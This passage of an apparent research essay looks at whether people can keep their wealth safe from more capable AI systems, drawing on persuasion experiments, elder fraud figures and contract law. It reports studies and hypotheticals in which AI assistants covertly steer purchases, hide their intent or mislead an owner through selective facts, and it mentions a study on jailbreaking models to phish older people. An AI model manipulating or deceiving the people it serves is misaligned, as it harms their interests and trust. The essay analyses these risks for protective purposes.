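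*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions, though it uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behavior. In rational persuasion, as the paper defines it, the persuader is open about their goals and relies on evidence that the other person can think over. Manipulation, which includes deception, bypasses or weakens that person's ability to reason. Coercion instead forcibly restricts the person's choices.

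An assistant can also mislead an owner without saying anything false. Suppose twenty facts bear on whether she should sell, ten on each side, and the assistant tells her only the ten in favor. If she thinks it is impartial, she will take them for a fair sample and conclude that the case for selling is overwhelming. She can ask what the other side would say if she knows that a commission depends on the sale. The assistant wrongs her by choosing facts for their effect while letting her believe that they are a fair summary.

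Advertisers and real-estate agents routinely choose which facts to present, and most adults expect it. That expectation is a reasonable defense for a counterparty, which owes an owner no loyalty, but a poor one for an assistant she consults because she thinks it is on her side.

### Undue influence in law

*Undue influence* is a ground for setting aside a transaction obtained through improper pressure or abuse of trust. English courts have dealt with abuse of trust for more than two centuries. The leading modern authority is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight cases about wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. One form of undue influence is overt pressure, such as unlawful threats, which the person complaining has to prove.

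The other form needs no overt act. It typically happens when a person trusts someone to look after her interests and he puts his own first. This is hard to prove directly, so a court will normally infer undue influence if she shows that she trusted him with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. To avoid that inference, he must produce evidence against it, and his explanation has to be more convincing the worse the deal is for her.

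The Lords kept the requirement that the transaction call for an explanation because without it every Christmas present from a child to a parent would be legally suspect. In certain relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, courts presume influence, so the weaker party need not prove that she trusted the other. Marriage is not one of these relationships, since a wife often has good reasons of her own to support her husband's business.

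The usual defense to a claim of undue influence is that the person took independent advice. The Lords treated such advice as evidence, but not as conclusive, because a person can fully understand what a large gift means and still be under the influence of whoever receives it. Lawyers for the wives called the system "a charade" in which solicitors gave perfunctory advice and the banks knew it. The Lords still decided that a bank could ordinarily rely on a solicitor's confirmation that he had advised the wife, because investigating every marriage would have been intrusive, expensive and often inconclusive. According to Estates Gazette, the solicitor must ordinarily try to make sure that the wife understands the nature and effect of the transaction. He can do that without finding out whether she is deciding freely.

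### A companion of six years

Suppose the widow has talked to her assistant every evening for six years and lets it manage her money. On its advice, she sells the $600,000 house for $450,000 to a subsidiary of the company that runs the assistant. The reasoning in *Etridge* would favor her, although none of its cases involved a machine. She relied on the assistant in financial matters, and a sale to the company's subsidiary at three quarters of the market price plainly calls for an explanation. She might also have better evidence than the wives had, if the company recorded every conversation and a court ordered it to hand over the records.

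People do come to trust AI companions in this way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who treated their companions' judgments and advice as reliable, including a man who kept asking a chatbot called Psychologist about a girl he liked. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that telling users they are talking to an AI does not stop them from forming a close emotional connection with it.

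The doctrine would help her less if the buyer were an innocent stranger. Traditionally, she could undo the sale only if the buyer knew about the abuse, and the House of Lords has relaxed that rule mainly for people who guarantee someone else's debts. If the price were fair, the sale might not call for an explanation, and she would have to prove the abuse some other way.

Small purchases would rarely reach a court. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) reports that Replika, a companion app, encouraged users to buy virtual outfits and upgrade to higher relationship tiers. Someone with $60,000 in savings who spent $50 a month on such things would lose 1 percent of her savings a year, even if no single purchase looked odd.

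It is also unclear who could give the widow independent advice. A lawyer can explain the contract and check the price, but he has only an hour with her, while the assistant has been talking with her for six years. Her daughter knows her better, but may hope to inherit the house. A second AI system could read the whole record and point out what the assistant left out. To be independent, it would have to come from a company that gained nothing from the sale, and preferably use a different model so that it did not share the assistant's blind spots.

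### Experiments with money

The strongest evidence about purchases comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers had 2,012 American e-book readers each choose a free book from a catalog of about 5,500, a random fifth of which they had secretly designated as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the promoted books afterwards, with those who noticed nothing scored as zero.

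| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant persuaded, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to an assistant made little difference unless it had instructions to persuade. When it did, the warning and the "Sponsored" labels lowered its success by less than 6 percentage points, which could be chance. The assistants rarely invented facts. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly, much like telling the widow only ten of the twenty facts. But the models chose their own tactics, so these tactics may not have caused the success.

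The readers don't seem to have disliked the books they chose. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of the book, those the assistant had persuaded kept it about as often as the others did. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. But people may have been defending a choice they had already made.

An owner loses money if the sponsored goods are overpriced. Suppose they cost 10 percent more than equally good alternatives, and persuasion shifts an extra 39 percent of her spending to them. She then pays about 4 percent more overall. If she has $1 million and spends $50,000 a year, she loses about $2,000 a year, or 0.2 percent of her wealth. This assumes people are as easy to steer when they spend their own money, which the experiment did not test.

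Donations are a purer test because the giver gets nothing back. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a text conversation, the 2,888 participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect. That would do little to protect the widow, because the persuasion needs to last only until she signs.

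In an investment experiment, Akbulut and colleagues asked 3,309 people in the United States, Britain and India to divide an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then argued for one of the funds under secret instructions, and in about half of the conversations it was also told to use manipulative tactics. A comparison group instead read cards selected to favor one fund. Among people who had leaned toward the other fund, 62 to 65 percent switched after talking to the AI and 35 percent after reading the cards. Everyone could then keep a small bonus, $1 in the American version, or stake it on the strategy they had just chosen. About 61 percent of those who talked to the AI staked some of it, compared with 52 percent of the card readers. The researchers measured all of this in one session, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

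Other results are weaker. In two experiments reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), 658 and 642 people read short charity appeals and could then divide ten cents between themselves and six charities. AI-written appeals raised slightly more than human-written ones.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI advice had no detectable effect on how much people gave to charity. Some of the 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to donate. They gave £25.80 on average after discussing it with ChatGPT, £28.30 after discussing it with another person, and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be chance. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But nobody had told the AI to persuade them, and it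 mostly went along with what they already wanted. When asked directly how to divide the prize, the model gave everything to charity all 20 times, yet in conversation it suggested giving about £37. Trusting an AI may have little effect on an owner's wealth unless someone gives the system a goal of its own.

The evidence on scams is thinner. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them, or 11 percent, clicked on a link. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, and clicking on a link doesn't show that someone would send money. But the volunteers knew they were in a study about email and may have been unusually careful. One who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

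### What makes AI persuasive

Three other experiments help explain these results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people, including champion debaters, argue about British policy. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. An assistant could apparently win an argument about the widow's house by giving reasons faster than she can check them.

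Convincing a widow that she should sell her house may not get her to sign, however. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 British adults and found that AI conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, for example, was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. The increase in signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. If house sales work similarly, a widow who has half thought of moving is in more danger than one who is determined to stay.

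Personalization has mattered less than many people feared. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier political study in which the amount of factual information in an AI system's messages affected persuasion more than personalization or model size did. In Caffier and colleagues' experiments, tailoring appeals to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion helped in one case, and tailoring them to the wrong reader hurt in the other. These details are crude compared with what a companion could learn about someone in six years, and none of these experiments tested personalization based on that much knowledge.

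The choice of technique also seems to matter less than one might expect. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) classified the persuader's tactics in 1,017 conversations about donating to charity. The type of tactic explained only about 1.5 percent of the variation in who gave, and appeals to guilt may have backfired. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that people did not stake their bonus significantly more often when Gemini was told to use manipulative tactics than when it was just given a goal and told not to deceive.

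### Could AI persuade anyone of anything?

Some people expect future AI systems to be persuasive enough to talk almost anyone into almost anything. AI systems are already more persuasive than the best humans in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people in their first two policy experiments, and none reliably beat the AI average. Among listeners who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. A persuader would not need superhuman ability to ruin some victims, since ordinary swindlers already talk some people out of their life savings.

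But even the best systems moved opinions by only about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the AI's advantage comes from making more claims, it should also be limited by how much people can read. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If the pattern continued, tripling the number again would add about 4 more, but the AI would have to write nearly 6,000 words in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A much more capable system might find a better method than making more claims, though these experiments give no sign of one.

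The stakes in these experiments were small. The largest sum was £97, which only a lottery winner would receive, and most experiments involved about a dollar or a free book. The persuaders were strangers who talked for minutes. Nobody has tested whether an AI system can talk a reluctant owner into selling her house, and an experiment in which people really lost their homes would be unethical. People might think much harder when so much is at stake, but they might also trust a companion of six years far more than a stranger in a paid survey. The evidence does not settle which effect would be larger.

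Even weak persuasion can do a lot of damage to an owner's wealth when the persuader can easily keep trying. Suppose a persuader has a 1 percent chance each week of talking an owner into a ruinous deal. If the attempts were independent, its chance of succeeding within a year would be about 41 percent (1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 0.41). In practice, some owners never give in and others learn from a narrow escape, so the attempts are not independent and fewer owners would be ruined than this figure suggests.

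Delay gives persuasion time to fade, but the delay may have to be long. Caffier and colleagues mention a study in which conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. A two-week waiting period might therefore achieve little by itself, especially if the assistant repeated its case every evening. It would work better if the widow had to talk to someone other than the assistant during that period.

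A spending limit caps the loss however persuasive the other side is. If the widow's bank never let more than $5,000 a month leave her account, she could not be talked out of all her savings in one evening. A clever persuader would then try to get her to lift the limit, so lifting it should take time or require another person's consent. Some legal restrictions on selling property work in a similar way.

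A second opinion could come from another AI system. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) found that AI models were better than people at detecting fraud and at resisting pressure from investors who wanted to believe in the scheme. But Maier and colleagues found that 87 percent of their AI advisers endorsed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47 percent of human advisers. The widow would probably get a more useful answer if she showed the second adviser the contract without saying that she hoped to sign it.

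## What elder financial exploitation shows

Older people dealing with swindlers are the nearest existing comparison to human owners dealing with smarter machines. The law protects their property, many have large savings, and some are losing the ability to judge the people who want those savings. They also stand to lose far more than participants in the persuasion experiments did.

*Elder financial exploitation* is the illegal or improper use of an older person's money or property for someone else's benefit. American agencies usually define an older person as someone aged 60 or over. The law forbids this form of wealth drain but often fails to stop it.

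### Strangers and trusted people

A stranger has to get the victim to send money or reveal a password, usually by pretending to be someone else. In *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, Novak (2026) describes an Alabama woman in her 60s who reported losing $350,000 to a man posing as the actor Johnny Depp.

Relatives and carers often already have access to an older person's money. A *power of attorney* is a document that lets one person act for another, for example in managing her finances. A son who holds one may be able to sell his mother's shares without asking her, but he must use the money for her benefit. If he spends it on himself, he is a disloyal agent, as is a court-appointed guardian who does the same. Refusing every unexpected offer can protect her from strangers, but not from someone who can sign for her.

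She may also never find out, or may not want to report her own son. American figures on fraud come mainly from complaints about strangers and businesses, so they probably miss most thefts by families and carers.

### What older Americans report losing

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.748 billion in 2025, 59 percent more than the year before. They filed 201,266 complaints, up 37 percent, with an average loss of $38,500 per complaint, counting those that involved no loss. They reported losing $3.5 billion to fake investments, $1 billion to fake technical support, and $584 million to romance and similar confidence scams.

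The number of complaints is a poor guide to the money lost. Nearly half of the increase in complaints came from phishing and spoofing, in which criminals use fake messages or addresses to get personal information. These complaints doubled but accounted for only 1 percent of older people's losses.

In 2025 the FBI also began recording whether complaints mentioned AI. Older people filed 3,143 complaints that mentioned it, with losses of $352 million, or 4.5 percent of their total losses. The true share could be much higher, because the bureau thinks many victims of investment scams don't realize how far AI may be involved.

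The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, covers fraud by phone and mail as well as online. According to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, by Rijo (2026), people over 60 reported losing just over $3 billion in 2025, up from about $600 million in 2020. About 123,000 of their reports involved a loss. More than half of the people who report fraud to the FTC don't give their age, so this total leaves out many older victims. Some people complain to both the FBI and the FTC, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

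According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), 6,769 older people reported losing $100,000 or more, up from 1,136 in 2020. They were 6 percent of the older people who reported a loss but accounted for 70 percent of the money lost, which works out to about $310,000 each.

### Estimating unreported losses

The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) explains how the agency estimates unreported losses. The agency relies on a study that matched the victims in nine FTC cases against the complaints in its database. On average, 2 percent of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7 percent in cases where it was higher.

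In 2024, Americans of all ages reported $154 million in losses of under $1,000 each and $12.6 billion in larger ones. Dividing each sum by its reporting rate gives about $8 billion and $188 billion, or $196 billion in all. The FTC attributes $81.5 billion of that to older people.

The weak point is the reporting rate for very large losses. People who lost $10,000 or more accounted for 93 percent of the money reported lost, but none of the nine cases had an average loss that high. Someone who has lost his life savings may be more likely to complain than someone who has lost $2,000, or he may be too ashamed to. If everyone who lost $10,000 or more complained, older people lost only $10.1 billion in 2024. If a quarter of them did, the same method gives about $25 billion.

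The FTC's range for 2025 is $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, Rijo reports. Congress's audit office, the GAO, has recommended a single government-wide estimate and a common definition of scams, but the FBI disagreed with both.

### How much of their wealth they lose

According to figures Novak cites, baby boomers, aged 62 to 80, own about 51 percent of the country's wealth, and people over 80 own about 11 percent. If American households owned only $100 trillion in total, people over 62 would own $62 trillion. The actual total is well over $100 trillion, so the percentages in this table are on the high side.

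| Measure of older people's losses in 2025 | Amount | Share of $62 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the FTC | $3.0 billion | 0.005% |
| Reported to the FBI | $7.7 billion | 0.012% |
| FTC's low estimate | $13.3 billion | 0.02% |
| FTC's high estimate | $119.5 billion | 0.19% |

Even at the highest rate, older people would lose only about 5 percent of their wealth to fraud over a 25-year retirement. Losing 1 percent a year would mean losing $620 billion, more than five times the FTC's high estimate. The table leaves out most thefts by relatives and carers, but if those came to another $119.5 billion, the total would still be less than 0.4 percent a year.

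Lawful fees may cost investors more than fraud does. Kadan and Manela estimate that active management costs about 0.5 percent of the American stock market's value a year.

Older people also seem to lose less than younger people in proportion to what they own. Among people who gave the FBI their age, those over 60 accounted for 46 percent of the losses, though they own more than 60 percent of the country's wealth. Younger people therefore reported losing nearly twice as much per dollar they owned. This may not be true of ordinary retirees, because much of older people's wealth belongs to the very rich, who can afford good advisers.

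Far more people lose a little than lose everything. If between 2 and 6.7 percent of victims complain, the 123,000 reports represent between 1.8 and 6.2 million older victims in 2025. That is roughly 2 to 8 percent of Americans over 60, and including victims who didn't give their age could double that share. Most of these victims probably lost small sums, since in a 2017 survey of fraud victims of all ages, which the FTC cites, half of those who had lost money lost $100 or less, and three quarters lost $250 or less.

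Losses of over $100,000 are much rarer. If 6.7 percent of those victims complain, about 100,000 older Americans lost that much in 2025, or one in 800. Over a 25-year retirement, the risk would be about 3 percent. Older Americans as a group are therefore keeping nearly all their wealth, but a few are losing most of theirs.

### Fading skill and lasting confidence

People often become worse at managing money in old age, and they may not notice. Missed bills can be an early sign of dementia, sometimes years before a diagnosis. By the time someone is diagnosed, they may have made many investment decisions while overestimating their own judgment.

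He may stay confident because nearly all of his decisions still turn out well. Suppose he gets 20 fraudulent offers a year. At 65 he falls for one in 10,000, so his risk of being cheated is 0.2 percent a year. At 80 he falls for one in 1,000, which raises the risk to 2 percent a year, or about 18 percent over the next decade. He still rejects 999 out of 1,000, so he has little reason to think he needs help. If he knew his judgment was slipping, he could put his money in an index fund or ask his daughter to check large payments.

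The FTC data are consistent with this pattern, though they don't prove that mental decline is the cause. Older adults are less likely than younger adults to report losing money to fraud, and about 74 percent of older adults' fraud reports in 2024 involved no loss. Yet they were nearly twice as likely as younger adults to report losing more than $100,000, though this may be because they had more to lose.

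Among people aged 80 and over who lost money, the median loss was $1,650, compared with $900 for everyone over 60. Someone else filed about 16 percent of the reports for people over 80, and the median loss in those cases was $6,000. Relatives may step in only when the loss is large, or people who need a relative to report a fraud may also be easier to cheat.

People with good judgment can still be cheated when they don't know the subject. A retired accountant who would spot a false invoice may not know whether a virus warning on his screen is real. Older adults were five times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to fake technical support, but less likely to report losing money to online shopping fraud, investment scams or fake jobs.

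### Stopping the payment

A bank can sometimes stop a fraud even when the victim believes in it completely. Trained staff may notice that a customer who has never wired money before wants to send all her savings to someone new. The bank can then use a *transaction hold* to delay the suspicious payment while it investigates. A customer can also name a *trusted contact*, whom the bank may call if it is worried about her but who has no power over her account. This works best if she chooses the contact early, while she can still judge whom to trust.

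Stolen money can sometimes be saved after it has left the victim's account. In May 2024, someone over 60 wired $75,000 to a scammer who claimed to work for the FTC, then quickly realized the mistake and reported it to the real FTC. The FBI's recovery team contacted the receiving bank and froze the full amount. HousingWire reports that in 2025 the team froze $32.9 million, about half of the $65.4 million at stake in elder fraud cases where it tried to stop a transfer. That $65.4 million was less than 1 percent of the losses older people reported to the FBI that year.

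The FBI also warns people who are still sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments. Deltaplex News' *FBI Reports Record $21 Billion Lost to Cybercrime in 2025* says that the bureau had alerted more than 8,000 victims of all ages and prevented an estimated $500 million in losses. That is about $62,500 per victim, though nobody knows how much they would have gone on to send. Reported losses to this type of fraud were $7.2 billion in 2025 alone.

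Scammers adapt to these safeguards. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for 56 percent of older people's losses in the FBI data, and a bank usually can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment. Scammers also try to keep families from finding out. Novak describes a Michigan woman in her 70s who lost $175,000 to another Johnny Depp impersonator, after the scammers told her to keep the payments secret from her family.

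Some scammers pose as the victim's protectors. Callers who claim to be from the FTC tell people their savings are at risk and they must move the money to keep it safe. Other scammers offer to recover what a victim lost in an earlier fraud. In 2025, 2,529 older people complained to the FBI about recovery scams.

Companies that handle payments may do too little to stop scams unless the law makes them. The FTC accused Walmart of processing money transfers for scam victims without properly training its staff or warning its customers. Walmart paid $10 million to settle the case and must now work to prevent such transfers. Refunds are small compared with losses. Americans reported losing $12.8 billion to fraud in 2024, and the FTC returned $311 million to consumers of all ages in fiscal year 2025. A Supreme Court ruling has made refunds harder to obtain.

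### How far the comparison with AI goes

Older people have protectors who are at least as capable as the swindlers. Judges, bank managers and adult children usually have full mental ability, and many of them love someone old. They also expect to grow old themselves, which gives them a selfish reason to maintain the rules that protect old people. If AI systems outmatched everyone, a widow's daughter would be no better than her mother at judging an offer, and a human judge might not understand it either. The widow would need other AI systems to protect her, and they would lack that selfish reason because they would not expect to become human.

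The weaker AI systems in Assadi's argument expect to become obsolete, but that mainly gives them a reason to oppose open seizure of property. They might not mind a human agreeing to a bad bargain, especially if they thought they could avoid such bargains themselves.

The gap in ability between an older person and a swindler is also tiny compared with the gap people fear from AI. The FBI says criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many cryptocurrency investment scams and force trafficking victims to do the work. These workers don't need to be cleverer than their targets, because they can lie about who they are and what they are selling. So the low rate of loss among older Americans is weak evidence about how people would fare against far more intelligent adversaries. AI could also make ordinary scams cheaper by letting scammers quickly produce thousands of conversations that differ from victim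 to victim.

Most older people were fully competent for decades before their judgment began to fade, long enough to form saving habits, buy a home and earn a pension that they can't easily send to a stranger. Someone who grew up among far more capable AI systems would never have dealt with them on equal terms. But she would know from the start that she was outmatched, and might accept strict limits more readily than a man who remembers being sharp. If the systems kept improving, though, a rule that protected her at 30 might fail at 50, even if her own mind had not changed.

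Old age also lasts only a few decades, and then the money usually passes to younger heirs who can work and save. If AI systems outmatched humans of every age, the heirs would be just as vulnerable and might have no wages to rebuild what their parents lost.

Most safeguards for older people also depend on someone recognizing a crime. A bank that suspects fraud has a reason to hold a payment, but it has much less reason to interfere when a customer overpays on a valid contract. The fraud figures mostly leave out overpriced but valid contracts, which could be the main danger when human owners deal with AI systems.

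A delay on large or unusual payments could still help. A bank clerk can see that a customer who normally spends $3,000 a month is about to send $300,000 without understanding the scheme. The delay would also work against a much cleverer scammer, as long as the clerk had the power to stop the payment and the scammer couldn't talk both the clerk and the customer out of waiting.

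## Mental capacity: a fixed threshold or a comparison

A bank clerk who holds a suspicious payment can usually only delay it. If there is no fraud and the customer insists, the bank has to send the money, because the decision is the customer's. In some cases, though, a court will let a customer undo a decision she has already made, or will give someone else the power to decide for her. How much this would help humans dealing with far more capable AI systems depends on whether judges test a person's ability against a minimum standard or compare it with the other party's.

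### Three legal models

Under the simplest model, *status*, lawmakers limit the powers of a whole class of people without looking at individuals. In most American states, a seventeen-year-old can cancel nearly any contract she signs, even if she is much cleverer than the adult who sold her the car. Her contract is *voidable*, so it stands until she has it set aside, while a *void* contract never has any effect. The seller usually can't stop her from cancelling by proving that he honestly believed she was twenty. Courts make minors pay a reasonable price for necessities so that people will still sell them food and shelter. Status rules are easy to apply but can be badly unjust. English law once denied married women most of the power to own property and make contracts, however able they were.

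The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, uses a *functional* test, one that looks at what a particular person can do. *Mental capacity* is the ability the law requires before it treats a decision as a person's own. Everyone must assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. Before treating her as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help her, and an unwise decision does not by itself show that she lacks capacity. She lacks it if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Assessors apply the test to a specific decision at a particular time, as Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains, so a man might be able to buy his groceries but not to sell his house. Older common-law tests may still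 apply alongside the Act to some decisions, particularly wills, according to *A Practical Guide to Assessing Mental Capacity* (Chantler, 2021).

English courts let a person who fails the test cancel a contract only if the other side knew, or should have known, that she lacked capacity. Many American courts let her cancel even if the other side didn't know, though they may refuse if the terms were fair and the parties can't be restored to their positions before the contract. If she already has a guardian, her contracts are often void.

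The third model compares the two parties. Courts do this under the doctrine of *unconscionability*, which lets them refuse to enforce a bargain when one side exploited the other's serious disadvantage. Australian and Canadian courts apply the doctrine differently.

| Model | What the court looks at | Usual result | Must the other side have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status (minors) | Her age | Voidable | No |
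| Functional test (England) | Whether she could make this decision | Voidable | Yes, or it should have known |
| Comparison (Australia) | Her special disadvantage against the other side | Voidable | Yes, or it should have known |
| Comparison (Canada) | Unequal bargaining power and a bad bargain | Court won't enforce it | No |

The functional test would do little to protect a healthy owner facing an AI system. If she can't follow a contract with ten thousand conditions, the cause is the contract's complexity, not an impairment of her brain, so she has capacity under the English Act and is free to sign. Her right to make unwise decisions then helps the seller.

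### Two unfair bargains

The leading Australian case is *Commercial Bank of Australia v. Amadio* (1983). As Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson describe it, elderly migrant parents gave a bank a mortgage guarantee to support the overdraft of a company their son controlled. The company failed, and a majority of Australia's highest court set the guarantee aside. The law firm Bransgroves lists the couple's disadvantages as their age, their language and their trust in their son. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers, in its summary of the case, also notes that the bank knew of their disability.

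The Amadios won because they were at a serious disadvantage against this bank in this transaction, and the bank could see it. They did not have to show that they lacked mental capacity, and they could presumably have understood a guarantee if someone had explained it properly. Once a customer proves that they were at such a disadvantage and that the bank could see it, the bank has to show that the deal was fair.

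In *Uber v. Heller* (2020), Canada's Supreme Court considered Uber's standard contract with drivers, which required them to arbitrate disputes in the Netherlands and pay a fee of US$14,500 up front (Lerners' *Heller v. Uber in the SCC, Part 3*). Canadian courts had disagreed about how unfair a bargain had to be to be unconscionable, and about whether the stronger party had to know of the other's weakness and exploit it (Law360 Canada's *SCC Uber decision provides clear guidance on unconscionability*). The majority required only that the parties have unequal bargaining power and that this result in an "improvident" bargain. Heller, the driver, had no power to negotiate, and Uber was far more sophisticated than he was, so the court refused to enforce the arbitration clause.

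Girgis (2020) explains that a bargain counts as improvident when the stronger side gains too much from it or the weaker side is left too badly off. It does not have to be grossly unfair. This definition could cover a seller who charges a patient $990 for a $1 treatment. The patient still gains a little, but a court might find that the seller took an undue share.

Judges assess improvidence as of the day the parties made the contract, so an investor can't undo a fair purchase just because the price later fell. If a Canadian court had applied this test to Ille's interest rate swap, it would have looked at the starting value of minus €80,000 and ignored most of the loss that followed.

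The Canadian rule also removes an incentive for sellers to stay ignorant. If a contract were voidable only when the seller knew of the customer's weakness, a company could protect its contracts by building an AI system that kept no record of how well customers understood what they bought. But the rule also burdens honest businesses. Duguid and Marshall (2020), writing for a law firm, complain that the court vastly expanded the doctrine without meaningful guidance, and that companies that contract with many individuals can no longer be sure their agreements will hold.

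### Wikler's puzzle

In 1979 the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked why societies let most adults make ruinous decisions but stop people with mild intellectual disabilities from doing the same. One natural justification leads to an unwelcome conclusion:

1. Other people may overrule some decisions of mildly impaired adults for those adults' own good.
2. What entitles them to do so is that they are much better at judging such decisions.
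3. Gifted people are much better at judging such decisions than average people are.
4. Gifted people may therefore overrule average people for their own good.

Average people who dislike the conclusion could deny that the gifted are so much better at running ordinary lives, since plenty of brilliant people lose their savings. But they couldn't say this of AI systems that really are far better than anyone at judging contracts and investments. They could instead deny that anyone may overrule mildly impaired adults, but then swindlers could deal with those adults freely.

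Wikler's threshold reply rejects the second premise. A champion racing driver may not take the keys from someone who has passed her driving test, because she drives well enough. Likewise, someone who can read a bill and keep track of a month's spending can run a household, and a mathematician would hardly do it better. On this view, people below the threshold need protection because they can't manage the task, and everyone above it has the same right to decide, even if others are much more capable.

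This reply needs an account of how much ability is enough. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, points out that people have the relevant abilities to different degrees, and that where to draw the line is a value judgment rather than a fact about their minds. If a person may decide only when there is more reason to trust her assessment of her interests than anyone else's, the threshold brings back the comparison it was meant to avoid. An AI system that was always the better judge would then always be entitled to overrule her.

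Den Hartogh rejects that answer because it would let people overrule anyone they were sure was making a mistake. He argues that governing one's own life is valuable in itself and that a person's standing as an equal depends on it. If he is right, the threshold need not rise just because AI systems become better judges. An owner should keep the right to decide even if she loses some money by using it.

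But he does not think the threshold should be the same for every decision. He would require more ability when a mistake could do more harm, so an owner might be free to buy a bicycle on her own but not to put her whole fortune into one company. The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that such a standard could make a patient competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it. Den Hartogh answers that a person who isn't competent to make a choice can't validly make it either way, though greater risk can still make the choice as a whole more demanding.

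Doctors tend to question a patient's competence only when she refuses what they recommend. An AI asset manager might do the same to clients who reject its advice. On den Hartogh's view, if a client isn't competent to refuse a plan, her agreement to it would have been invalid too. So a manager that wanted to rely on its clients' agreement would also have to accept their refusals.

### A threshold that others can raise

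How much ability a person needs also depends on how complicated life is. Someone who could manage cash and a simple lease may struggle with adjustable mortgages and pension options. People of roughly average ability designed those institutions to suit themselves. If far more able people designed them, they might suit nobody else.

Wikler returned to the problem in a 2009 book chapter about cognitive enhancement. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Human Enhancement* describes his fear that unenhanced people might be unable to cope in a society designed by much cleverer people to suit themselves. He concluded that neither the comparison nor the threshold would then give them a secure right to run their own lives. Insisting on that right might even be unfair, because it would burden more intelligent people.

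The philosopher Allen Buchanan has raised a similar worry, that enhanced people could raise the threshold by making institutions more demanding. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, sets out the analogy behind it. Most people think ordinary adults are entitled to have democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. Beings capable of far more sophisticated cooperation might claim the same right, even if their institutions kept everyone else from participating effectively. Douglas treats this exclusion as a real harm to ordinary humans but notes that enhanced people might also benefit them through lower prices and faster scientific progress.

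Douglas is writing about political participation, but the same could happen to contracts. If AI systems replaced a two-page lease with one that adjusted the rent daily according to hundreds of variables, the new lease might lead to better use of the building yet be too complex for any human tenant to understand. If a court applying the functional test kept the rule that incapacity must come from an impairment, healthy tenants would have to honor leases they could not understand. If it dropped the rule, those tenants would lose the power to rent a home for themselves.

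Wikler's point about fairness is weaker for AI systems than for enhanced people. A gifted person who has to deal in simple contracts gives up part of a limited life. An AI system could probably run a simple version of a market for humans alongside its own, at a trivial cost to a rich economy. The main loss would be the gains from more complicated contracts, which are unlikely to be large for a family renting an apartment but could be far larger for someone who owned a power station.

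### When everyone is at a disadvantage

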